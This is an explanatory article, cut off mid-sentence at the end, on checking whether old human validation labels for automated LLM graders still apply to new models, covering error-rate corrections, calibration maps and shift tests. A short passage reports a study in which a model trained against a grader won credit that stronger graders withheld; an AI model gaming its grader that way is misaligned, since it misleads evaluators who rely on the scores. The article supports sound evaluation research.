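# Detecting when human validation data no longer transfers to a new AI model

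## What is reused when a new model is graded, and when reuse is valid

Automated grading means using a computer program, usually a large language model, to score another AI model's outputs. Multiple-choice tests hardly need a language model, because a few lines of code can compare each answer with the answer key. Open-ended tasks, such as explaining a drug interaction or summarizing a contract, have many acceptable answers, so a person or a program has to read and mark each response. Papers call such a program a judge, an autograder or a grader.

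The main attraction of automated grading is its lower cost. Expert human grading is expensive and slow, as RAND points out in a report on autograders, while an automated grader can mark thousands of answers by the same criteria. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, names scale and consistency as the method's strengths in its best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide also recommends keeping the rubric and the grader the same when comparing models, so that a difference in scores reflects the outputs and not the marking.

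Graders make mistakes, and according to the same guide, evaluators should check them against human judgements on a representative sample. The evaluator collects outputs, has people label them, runs the grader over the same outputs and counts the disagreements. Outputs with both a human label and a grader's mark form a *human validation set*. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, has one with physicians' labels on 997 items from 77 cases, and the project compared its candidate graders against those labels. Human labels are imperfect too. Two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of the 911 items that both read in identical wording. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still treats the human label as the truth, and lists this among the limits of its method.

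Collecting human labels again costs money, which is a reason to reuse them. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which probes medical benchmarks by planting errors in answers, kept GPT-4.1 as its HealthBench grader because the benchmark's original 2025 paper had found it the best grader, and for consistency with the original settings. This choice is sensible, but it means that the evidence about the grader comes from answers written by models from 2025 or earlier. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, advise including several models' responses in a validation set, because a grader's biases can be specific to one model. An existing validation set cannot include responses from a model that did not exist when people labeled it.

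Old labels *transfer* to a new model if the grader's errors on the new model's outputs match the errors measured on the validation set, within a *tolerance*. The tolerance is the largest error from reuse that is acceptable for the decision being made, and the evaluator should set it before looking at any results. The evaluator can use the labels to estimate the grader's error rates or to fit a function that turns a grader score into an expected human label. These two uses require different things to stay constant, even when they draw on the same labels.

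### The grader's error rates

For a grader that passes or fails each answer, *sensitivity* is the share of good answers it passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers it fails. *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

Suppose that half of the old models' answers were right, and that the grader had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, so that J is 0.75. Out of every 1,000 old answers, 500 were right and the grader passed 450 of them. It also passed 75 of the 500 wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore 0.525, a little above the truth. In general, if a share θ of the answers is right,

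pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collot and colleagues derive from this equation that if a grader makes errors at the same rates on two models, the difference in their pass rates is J times the difference in their true quality. If J is 0.75, the measured improvement is three quarters of the real one.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

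Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve (5.3 percent) tested positive. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, both from a separate validation study, the corrected prevalence is 2.4 percent. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate, and most of it comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The formula fails when J is zero, because the pass rate is then the same whatever the true rate is. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

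Suppose a new model is right 70 percent of the time, though the evaluator does not know this, and the grader's error rates on its answers are the same as before. Of every 1,000 answers, the grader passes 630 of the 700 right ones and 45 of the 300 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 0.675. Without any new labels, the evaluator can correct this to (0.675 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.70, the model's true accuracy.

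Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives an equivalent form of the correction, which divides the change in the pass rate by J and adds the result to the old share of right answers. In this example, that gives 0.50 + (0.675 − 0.525) / 0.75 = 0.70, the same as before. Fiedler calls this kind of calibration "judge-centric" because the error rates describe the grader rather than any one model. Adding a model then requires only a run of the grader.

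For reuse to be valid, Lee and colleagues require that the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Formally, the probability of each verdict given the true label must be the same on the new outputs as on the validation set. The share of right answers can differ between the two sets. In a simulation, they varied that share from 0.25 to 0.75 in the validation set while holding it at 0.5 in the new outputs, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained accurate throughout. Edwards and colleagues state the same requirement in epidemiological terms, saying that sensitivity and specificity must be transportable to the new study.

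Lee and colleagues find the condition plausible because evaluators run the same grader with the same prompt on both sets. This is weaker support than it seems, and they acknowledge in their appendix that answer length, style or the type of prompt could break the condition. For example, a grader might pass 95 percent of right answers when they are short and 85 percent when they are long. If half the old right answers were short and half were long, its measured sensitivity would be 0.90. On a new model that writes only long answers, its sensitivity would be 0.85, even though the grader is the same. In the appendix, they suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting within each group and then combining the results. This works only for features that have been measured. Fiedler tested reuse across models on real data and found cases where J differed sharply from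 one model to the next.

Even when reuse is valid, the new estimate includes sampling error from the old labels. In the running example, if the validation set held 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95 percent interval of about 6 points on either side of 0.70, however many new answers the grader marks.

### The calibration map

Many graders return a score, say from 0 to 10. A *calibration map* is a function, fitted on the validation set, that predicts the human label from that score. In the simplest version in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), a higher score never gets a lower prediction. A fuller version also takes answer length into account, because graders often favor long answers regardless of their quality. To evaluate a new model, the evaluator runs the grader on its answers, converts each score with the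 map, and averages the predictions.

For a pass/fail grader, the map has only two values. In the running example, 525 of every 1,000 old answers passed, and 450 of those were right, so a pass converts to 0.857. Of the 475 that failed, 50 were right, so a fail converts to 0.105. The new model has a pass rate of 0.675, so its estimated accuracy is 0.675 × 0.857 + 0.325 × 0.105, or about 0.61. Its true accuracy is 0.70, which is closer to the raw pass rate than to this estimate. An evaluator using the map would wrongly conclude that the model falls short of a 65 percent bar.

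The trouble is that the map's values depend on how often the old models were right. Among the new model's passed answers, 630 of 675 are right, which is 0.933. Among its failed answers, 70 of 325 are, which is 0.215. Both shares went up because a better model leaves more right answers in each pile. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the share of positives that are true ones:

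sensitivity × θ / (sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ))

The share of a grader's flags that are correct depends on θ, the true rate of violations, so it doesn't transfer to a new model with a different θ. The effect can be much larger than in the running example. Collot and colleagues report a grader for safety violations with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85. On a set where 8.3 percent of responses were violations, only 32 percent of its flags were correct. With the same error rates and an even split of violations and safe responses, about 84 percent would be correct.

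So a better model can make the map inaccurate without changing the error rates. The *residual* of an output is its human label minus the value the map predicts for it. Landesberg and Narayan show that the true average for a new model, minus the map's estimate of it, equals the mean residual on that model's outputs. The map therefore gives the right average if and only if the mean residual is zero. In the running example, the mean residual is 0.70 − 0.61, or roughly +0.09. An evaluator could estimate it by having people label a small sample of the new answers.

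This condition is fairly modest. The map may overrate a model's medical answers and underrate its legal ones, and the two errors can cancel in the mean. The condition matters for estimating a model's mean score accurately. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better can use a biased map, as long as the bias is about the same for both.

Lee and colleagues compare five estimators and the assumption behind each. The results below are for the new model in the running example, whose true share of right answers is 0.70.

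| Estimator | Result | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the old human labels | 0.50 | The new model is right as often as the old ones |
| Raw pass rate | 0.675 | The grader's mistakes in the two directions cancel |
| Pass rate plus the old average gap between human label and verdict | 0.65 | The average gap is the same |
| Calibration map | 0.61 | Passed answers are right as often as before, and so are failed ones |
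| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.70 | Sensitivity and specificity are the same |

The third row is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*, a family of methods that combines many machine predictions with a few human labels. It is unbiased when the human labels are for the new model's outputs. The 0.65 comes from using the gap measured with the old labels instead.

The map is sometimes safer to reuse than the grader's error rates. Suppose that a developer takes the old model, runs the same grader on its answers and discards a random half of those that fail. Passed answers are still right 85.7 percent of the time and failed ones 10.5 percent, so the map correctly estimates that 62 percent of the remaining answers are right. But the grader's sensitivity on those answers is now 0.95 and its specificity 0.74, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old rates gives 72 percent. The evaluator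 therefore has to ask how the new outputs came to differ. The error rates are more likely to hold if the model simply got better at the task, and the map is more likely to hold if someone selected the outputs by the grader's verdict.

### Output shift and conditional shift

An *output shift* is a difference in distribution between the new model's outputs and those of earlier models. For example, the new model might write bulleted lists where earlier models wrote paragraphs. If bullets affect neither the human labels nor the grader's verdicts, the old labels are as valid as before.

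A *conditional shift* occurs when outputs with the same observed features, or the same score, receive different human labels on average than they did before. For example, a new model might invent references in answers that have the same length, tone and grader score as well-sourced old answers. People who look up the references would mark the new answers wrong.

Using the same test questions does not ensure that earlier human validation data still applies. Landesberg and Narayan warn that even when the prompts are identical, a new model's style can interact with the grader's bias, so that a given score no longer corresponds to the same human label.

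The kind of shift an evaluator faces depends partly on what the evaluator observes. In the running example, an evaluator who records only pass or fail faces a conditional shift, because passed answers are now right 93 percent of the time instead of 86, even though people reading the full text would label any given answer as they did before. Similarly, the grader that is harder on long answers changes in overall sensitivity, but its sensitivity on long answers stays the same, so an evaluator who records length can find the cause without new labels. Invented references are much harder to detect because they don't show up in an answer's length or tone.

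### False alarms, misses and power

Most checks for transfer are statistical tests. A *two-sample test* measures how far apart two samples are, such as old and new outputs, and compares that distance with what chance alone would produce if both came from the same distribution. The threshold is usually set so that chance alone would exceed it 5 percent of the time. A signal becomes a *trigger* when the evaluator decides in advance to collect more human labels if it crosses its threshold.

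A *false alarm* is a trigger that prompts new labeling when the old labels would have served. A *miss* occurs when the old labels no longer transfer but the signal does not cross its threshold. Both terms depend on what the evaluator means to reuse. With 1,000 outputs on each side, a rise in the pass rate from 0.525 to 0.675 is almost seven standard errors, and any reasonable test will flag it. That is a false alarm for an evaluator reusing the error rates, but a correct alarm for one reusing the map.

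*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. Suppose the grader's true specificity on the new model's answers is 0.75, down from 0.85. Specificity is measured only on wrong answers, and only 30 percent of the new answers are wrong, so 200 fresh human labels yield about 60 useful ones. A standard test at the 5 percent level that treats the old figure as exact would detect the drop a little more than half the time with 200 labels, and about 97 percent of the time with 800.

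A test that finds no difference may just have too little data to detect one. With enough data, the test flags differences too small to affect any decision. An *equivalence test* addresses both problems by presuming that the difference exceeds the tolerance. The evaluator may reuse the labels only if the data rule that out.

An evaluator with a new model and an old validation set can use four signals. Two-sample tests on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, can show whether the new outputs resemble the old ones. A shift in the distribution of the grader's scores can mean that the grader is responding differently or that the model has improved. Several graders may disagree more on outputs that some of them misjudge. In a *sentinel audit*, people label a small sample of the new outputs. This is the only one of the four signals that compares the grader with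 human judgement of the new model.

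## How reused labels distort a new model's result

In the running example so far, the grader had the same error rates on the new model's answers as on the old model's. Suppose instead that the new model writes more persuasively and the grader passes more of its answers, both right and wrong. Sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.92, and specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.65. The new model is still right 70 percent of the time.

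Out of every 1,000 new answers, the grader passes 644 of the 700 right ones and 105 of the 300 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 0.749. An evaluator who doesn't know that the grader's error rates have changed applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old rates and gets (0.749 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75, or about 0.80. The true accuracy is 0.70, so the correction doubles the error from about 5 points to about 10. If the evaluator approves models at 75 percent accuracy, this model would narrowly and correctly fail on the raw pass rate, but it passes easily after the correction.

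The usual confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem because it accounts only for sampling error. With 100 right and 100 wrong old answers in the validation set, and a very large number of new outputs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.86 and excludes the true value. Adding more old labels makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. With 500 of each, the interval narrows to between 0.77 and 0.83.

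A fall in specificity like this one is plausible. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weaker graders accept more wrong answers when they can read the reasoning behind them, so a new model that shows more of its reasoning could lower a grader's specificity. Training a model against a grader can also lower that grader's specificity. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against one grader earned credit from it that stronger graders did not give.

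### Why the error grows as J shrinks

The equation for the pass rate can also take this form:

pass rate = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

Each extra point of true accuracy raises the pass rate by J points, so the correction divides by J. But it also divides changes in the pass rate that come from the grader rather than the model. In the example, the old error rates would have produced a pass rate of 0.675. The actual rate is 0.749, and the 7.4-point difference comes entirely from the grader's new leniency. Dividing 7.4 by J (0.75) gives the error of 9.9 points.

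To get the general formula, compare the actual pass rate with the one that the old error rates would have produced at the same θ. A change in sensitivity affects only the right answers, which are a share θ of the total, and a change in specificity affects only the wrong ones. Dividing the combined effect by the old J gives the error of the reused correction:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

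Fiedler derives the same expression, which in the example gives (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20) / 0.75, or 0.099 again. The same two changes would have added more to the estimate if the grader had been worse to begin with, 15 points with an old J of 0.5 and 25 points with an old J of 0.3.

The direction of the changes also matters. A grader that becomes more lenient passes more right answers and more wrong ones, and both effects inflate the estimate. If the grader instead gets better at recognizing both kinds of answer, the two effects partly cancel. The reused correction can therefore be wrong even if J is unchanged. For example, if sensitivity rose to 0.95 and specificity fell to 0.80, J would still be 0.75, but the corrected estimate would be almost 7 points too high.

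Choosing another estimator doesn't remove the factor of 1/J. Fiedler considers PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference that adjusts the weight given to the grader's verdicts. With human labels for the new model, PPI++ can lower that weight when the grader is poor. With labels only for an old model, the weight must be 1/J for the estimate to be right when the error rates match, which makes PPI++ identical to the Rogan-Gladen correction.

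A change in the grader shifts the calibration map's estimate less than the correction's, but only because a change in the model also shifts it less. In the example, the map's estimate of 0.67 is closer to the truth than the correction's 0.80, but this is luck. The map underestimates the improved model by about 9 points, as before, and the grader's leniency happens to offset almost 6 of them. Landesberg and Narayan likewise found that their map's bias grew in proportion to the change in the share of good outputs.

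### Reuse between two real models

Fiedler first studied reuse in simulations. Two models differed in true accuracy by 5 points, and the correction for both used labels from the first model alone. In one set of simulations, the grader's J was 0.3 on the first model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on the second. The bias of the shared correction grew steadily with the gap between these values. At the largest gap, the correction was further from the truth than the raw pass rates, and its confidence intervals contained the truth less often.

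In the other set, the gap in J stayed at 0.05 while the grader's overall quality varied. Even at moderate values of J, the shared correction's 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time. These conditions were fairly mild, because sensitivity and specificity rose together and their effects partly cancelled.

Fiedler then tested reuse on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Qwen 2.5 7B stood in for the established model with existing labels, and Gemma 3 12B stood in for the new model without any. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked a grader whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the grader's errors and the rest as the test.

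The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the grader. Each difference is Gemma 3's value minus Qwen 2.5's, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Subject | Difference in J | True difference in accuracy | Raw difference | Shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 |
| Math | −0.119 (−0.253 to +0.016) | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 |
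| Law | −0.042 (−0.152 to +0.071) | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 |
| Engineering | −0.104 (−0.245 to +0.038) | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was almost 5 points better than Qwen, but the shared correction made it look 33 points worse. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.493 to −0.194, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong ranking. The error came mainly from a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large passed 99 percent of Qwen's right answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's pass rate with Qwen's error rates gave an accuracy of 24 percent, while its true accuracy was 77 percent. The error formula accounts for about 46 points of this 52-point underestimate. With a second grader, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction also gave the wrong ranking, with an estimated difference of −0.218.

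Comparing J on the two models would have caught the problem in biology but not in math, where the interval for the difference in J included zero for both graders and so would not have ruled out sharing the labels. The models were practically tied in math, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points with one grader and 6 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats an interval for the difference in J that includes zero as necessary for reuse but not sufficient.

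The math and engineering results also show why it's better to check sensitivity and specificity separately. In math, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma's answers, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. When Fiedler combined sensitivity and specificity into J, the uncertainty in specificity, which was estimated from far fewer answers, hid this difference. In engineering, specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers and sensitivity was about 5 points higher, the same pattern of leniency as in the running example. These changes partly cancelled in J, but both raised the estimate of Gemma's accuracy, which came out at 61 percent instead of 39.

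The shared correction did so badly at comparing models because it divides the raw difference by J. This can make a wrong ranking look more decisive but can never reverse it. In all eight combinations of the four subjects and two graders, the corrected difference was further from the true difference than the raw difference was.

Reuse did better at estimating Gemma's own accuracy, where it was more accurate than the raw pass rate in three of the eight cases. In the clearest case, law with Mistral Large, the raw pass rate was 72 percent, the true accuracy was 33 percent and the reused correction gave 35 percent. The correction's interval still ran from 0 to 65 percent because J was only 0.18.

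Labels for the new model help, but they can't make up for a very poor grader. In biology, Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was 0.09. With separate labels for each model, the Rogan-Gladen correction gave an interval from −0.64 to +0.53, too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate with separate labels, +0.149, had the right sign but was three times the true difference.

These results show how large the damage can be, but they don't establish how common it is. Hiding the answer letter made grading harder than usual, and J never rose above 0.67, compared with 0.75 in the running example. The study also compared only two models, from different developers. The two had similar accuracy, though, so reuse can fail even without a large difference in quality.

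### Stronger models' answers can be harder to grade

Evaluators usually want to reuse labels when a newer, better model arrives. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation for language models fine-tuned to grade, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Their main dataset was DeepScaleR, which contains 40,000 competition-style math problems. They sorted nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 percent.

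For each problem, they paired a right answer with a wrong answer from the same model, and the grader had to pick the right one. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders, so a grader that always favored the first answer would score zero. They trained three language models as graders on answers from the weaker group, using three training methods for each. Then they tested all nine graders on both groups' answers to the same new problems.

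All nine graders were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training new graders on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, the losses were only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the gains were up to 4.4 points.

Out-of-date training can't be the whole explanation, because the same three language models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the stronger models' math answers before any training as graders. Some of the loss must come from the answers themselves. For instance, a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Evaluators therefore can't assume that they will avoid this problem by using a general-purpose model as the grader.

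The labels in this study come from answer keys, not from people. This makes the drop in accuracy easy to measure, but the size of the drop on tasks without a single right answer remains unknown. Singh and colleagues also kept only problems on which a model gave both right and wrong answers in 20 attempts, which excluded those that were very easy or very hard for it. Accuracy at choosing between two answers doesn't determine sensitivity or specificity, so these losses can't go into the error formula.

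Retraining the grader does not replace new validation. The retrained grader makes different errors from its predecessor. The evaluator can measure those errors on the old labeled outputs, but the results apply only to the old models' answers.

Graders that run code instead of reading text can have a related problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which automated tests check whether a model has fixed a real software problem. Three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. Most of the flawed tests rejected correct fixes because they required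 something that the task description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. Such flaws matter little while models fail most of the hard tasks anyway, but by the time of the audit the best score was 80.9 percent, so flawed tests could account for most of the remaining failures. A fixed set of tests can lose sensitivity, in the sense used for graders, as models improve, because more of the correct solutions are for tasks with bad tests.

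This case is only an analogy for labels failing to transfer, because the engineers had validated tasks and tests, not the outputs of earlier models. OpenAI also did not report the tests' error rates for each model. Another reason OpenAI dropped the benchmark was that models had been trained on some of the solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some of those tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass.

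### When the score transfers but the margin of error doesn't

A third use of old human data is to estimate how far off a score might be. Kargi and Salinas (2026) found in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that these estimates can fail even when the scores remain accurate.

Kargi and Salinas wanted to predict a new model's human rating without collecting votes on that model. They worked with data from LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The votes produce an Elo rating for each model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. A grader scored both answers in each comparison, and a curve fitted to old human votes converted the difference in scores into a probability that people would prefer one answer. They calculated the new model's rating from these probabilities.

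To add a margin of error, they used *conformal prediction*, a method that sets the width of an interval from past errors. For models with both a human rating and a grader-based one, they measured the gap between the two in units of the estimated sampling error. They then chose a multiplier large enough for the intervals to cover 90 percent of models. The guarantee holds if new models resemble those used to choose the multiplier.

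Kargi and Salinas then applied the curve and the multiplier from one LMArena dataset to another with newer models. The curve transferred well. Averaged over five graders, its typical error was 23.9 Elo points, compared with 23.0 for a curve fitted to the new data. With the old multiplier, however, the 90 percent intervals contained the human rating only 71.2 percent of the time. Coverage rose to 94.0 percent after the researchers reset the multiplier using human ratings for some of the newer models.

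The results were similar on a French dataset, where the curve again transferred well but coverage fell to 82.4 percent before the reset. An evaluator who checked only the average error would have approved reuse in both cases and then reported intervals that were too narrow.

The five graders did not include two Qwen models whose scores had largely stopped predicting human votes on the French data, so the curve's good result comes from graders already known to work. But margins of error based on older data don't always become unreliable. When Kargi and Salinas used only data from before a May 2025 cutoff to rate models that appeared later in the same dataset, the intervals covered 93.0 percent of the human ratings on average.

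### Setting the tolerance

An error of 10 points could be harmless in a rough progress report but could lead to the wrong choice between two leading models. An evaluator can work out in three steps how much error is acceptable.

1. Decide the largest total error that the decision can bear.
2. Subtract the expected sampling margin, unless the decision rule already allows for it. The remainder is the tolerance. If nothing remains, the evaluator needs more data even if the old labels transfer perfectly.
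3. To reuse error rates, multiply the tolerance by J. This gives the largest shift in the pass rate that changes in the grader may cause. The error formula then converts it into limits on the changes in sensitivity and specificity.

The third step isn't necessary for a calibration map. Its error is the mean residual, which simply has to stay within the tolerance.

#### Reporting an absolute score

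Suppose an evaluator wants to publish an accuracy within 10 points of the truth. With 100 right and 100 wrong old answers, and a very large number of new ones, the sampling margin is about 6 points, which leaves a tolerance of 4 points. With a J of 0.75, that tolerance allows changes in the grader to shift the pass rate by at most 3 points in either direction.

How much sensitivity or specificity can change depends on the new model's true accuracy, which the evaluator doesn't know yet. If it is 70 percent, specificity can change by 10 points or sensitivity by about 4, as long as the other stays the same. If it is 90 percent, specificity can change by 30 points or sensitivity by about 3. The evaluator should therefore check the limits over the whole range of plausible accuracies and use the strictest. Even a slight drop in sensitivity can matter for a strong model, because so many of its answers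 are right.

Adding the sampling margin and the tolerance together is cautious, since the two errors may point in opposite directions and partly cancel. But it would be risky to count on them cancelling, because the error from reuse doesn't average out over more outputs.

#### Deciding whether a model passes a threshold

For a pass threshold, the evaluator needs to decide how low a passing model's true accuracy can acceptably be. Suppose the threshold is 75 percent, and passing a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent or less would be a serious mistake. The evaluator can account for sampling error by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 75 percent. That leaves the whole 5-point gap for error from reused labels, so the tolerance is 5 points.

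Only overestimates count against this tolerance, because underestimates can't cause a bad model to pass. An evaluator who also worries about rejecting good models needs a second limit for underestimates. Checking a model at 70 percent accuracy is enough. As long as the grader does better than chance on the new answers, less accurate models get lower estimates, so they can't pass if that model doesn't.

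In the running example, a tolerance of 5 points allows the pass rate to shift by 3.75 points, so with sensitivity unchanged, specificity could fall from 0.85 to about 0.73. Specificity fell to 0.65 and sensitivity rose, so the pass rate shifted by 7.4 points and the error was about twice the tolerance. With 500 right and 500 wrong old answers, and many new ones, the lower end of the interval is 0.77, so the model would pass even though its true accuracy is 0.70.

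#### Ranking two close models

Ranking two models leaves the least room for error when their scores are close. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points between two models that are each right about 70 percent of the time, and the grader gives them different verdicts on a fifth of the questions. With 1,000 questions, Fiedler's variance formula gives a sampling margin of about 3.7 points, which is larger than the difference. With 5,000 questions, the margin is about 1.7 points, which leaves 1.3 points of room for error.

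Multiplying by a J of 0.75 gives a shift of about 1 point in the pass rate. A 1.4-point difference in the grader's sensitivity between the two models would use up the whole tolerance. In Fiedler's math comparison, Mistral Large's sensitivity differed by 6 points.

Grader errors distort a comparison less when they are the same for both models. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.92 and its specificity 0.65 on both, the old correction shrinks the difference to about three quarters of its true size but still ranks the models correctly. On Fiedler's law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by 39 points, yet the raw difference was almost exactly right. Fiedler attributes this to luck, because nothing ensures that two models' errors will cancel.

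*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows the opposite case in a simulated drug trial where automated annotators record side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the study's scale. An annotator that made random errors put it at 0.62. Two others were more accurate overall, but each missed side effects mainly in one of the two groups, and their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43. Choosing the most accurate annotator would therefore have given a worse estimate of the drug's effect than choosing the one with random errors.

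The same caution applies to Elo ratings. In the main results of Kargi and Salinas, the best grader's typical 90 percent interval was about 74 points wide, or 37 points on either side. A model with a 37-point lead wins only about 55 percent of comparisons, and many contests between leading models are that close. For near ties, Fiedler recommends collecting labels for each model separately and making a weaker claim when the grader's error rates differ between the models.

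## What can be learned without new human labels

In the running example, the grader passes 74.9 percent of the new model's answers. This could mean that the model is right 80 percent of the time and the grader's error rates haven't changed, or that the model is right 70 percent of the time and the grader has become more lenient. The model clears the 75 percent bar only in the first case, and running the grader on more answers wouldn't show which case is true.

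Evidence that requires no new human labels, such as the text of the answers, the spread of the grader's scores or the verdicts of a second grader, cannot show whether the validation data still transfers without an assumption about how human labels relate to what the evaluator observes.

### Two worlds with the same data

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that old labels and new unlabeled outputs cannot always determine a new model's accuracy. In their example, all of the new model's outputs have the same observed features and the same grader score, and either 25 percent or 75 percent of them are right. The available data are identical in both cases, so any procedure gives the same accuracy estimate, q, in both. Its errors in the two cases, |q − 0.25| and |q − 0.75|, add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The best choice is q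 = 0.5, which is off by 0.25 in either case.

A cleverer procedure or more unlabeled outputs would not reduce the unavoidable error, but ruling out one of the worlds in advance would. If the evaluator already knew that the true share was between 68 and 72 percent, the same argument would give an unavoidable error of only 2 points. Label-free signals can therefore still be useful, but their value depends on what the evaluator can justifiably assume.

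Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general version for classifiers, which include pass/fail graders. Even someone who knows the old labeled distribution and the new unlabeled one perfectly can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions determine how labels depend on inputs there. Garg and colleagues also show that two standard assumptions can give different answers from the same data. The unlabeled data can't be used to determine which answer is right. The calibration map and the Rogan-Gladen correction disagreed in a similar way earlier in the running example.

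Adding graders doesn't remove the problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, allow the errors of several language models to depend on each other in any way, which is realistic for models with similar training data. The true share of right answers could then be anything from 0 to 100 percent, whatever verdicts the graders give. Assuming that right answers get at least as many passes as wrong ones doesn't narrow the range, because graders that can't tell the two apart also satisfy that assumption.

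Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity do narrow it. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, Chen and colleagues show that

(pass rate + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ pass rate / a

with the range cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the grader's sensitivity on the new answers is at least 0.85 and its specificity at least 0.60. With a pass rate of 0.749, the model's accuracy is then between 58 and 88 percent. This is an honest answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model clears 75 percent. If the evaluator uses the old rates of 0.90 and 0.85 as the minimums, the range shrinks to between 70.5 and 83 percent and just misses the true value, because the real specificity is below its supposed minimum.

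### The same accuracy gap can hide very different errors

An evaluator with only a few labels for the new model might use them to check whether it is about as accurate as the old models. If it is, they might take a shortcut and reason that the old calibration map should still work. This check still requires some new labels.

A second construction by Afrin and Shihab shows why the shortcut fails. A grader scores half of the outputs 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the old data, the scores match the actual share of right outputs, which is 25 percent for the low-scoring outputs and 75 percent for the high-scoring ones. Two new datasets have the same mix of scores. The first keeps this relationship, while the second reverses it, so that 75 percent of the low-scoring outputs are right and 25 percent of the high-scoring ones. Half of the outputs are right in all three datasets, so the accuracy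 gap is zero for both new ones. But the *calibration error*, the average distance between a score and the actual share of right outputs at that score, is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

How much this matters depends on what the map is used for. In the reversed dataset, the residuals average to zero, so the map still gives the correct average accuracy. But an evaluator who sends low-scoring outputs to people for review would be sending the better ones.

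If the map was right on average for the old outputs, its calibration error on the new ones is at least the accuracy gap minus the change in its average prediction. In the earlier case where the model improved and the grader's error rates stayed the same, accuracy rose by 20 points and the map's average prediction by only 11, so the calibration error was at least 9 points. A large difference proves that the map has failed, but the map may also have failed when the difference is small.

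### When old labels can be reweighted

There is also a positive result. Suppose the new model writes the same kinds of answers as earlier models, only in different proportions. The evaluator can then count each old labeled answer more or less heavily, until the old set has the same mix as the new outputs. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. The weight for an answer with features x is the density ratio:

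w(x) = share of new outputs with features x / share of old outputs with features x

and the identity is

average error on new outputs = average of w(x) × error on old outputs

It holds under two conditions. There must be no conditional shift, meaning that new outputs with features x get the same labels and grader scores as old outputs with those features. There must also be *overlap*, meaning that every kind of output the new model writes appears among the old outputs.

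Suppose the answers in the running example fall into three groups by how much explanation they give.

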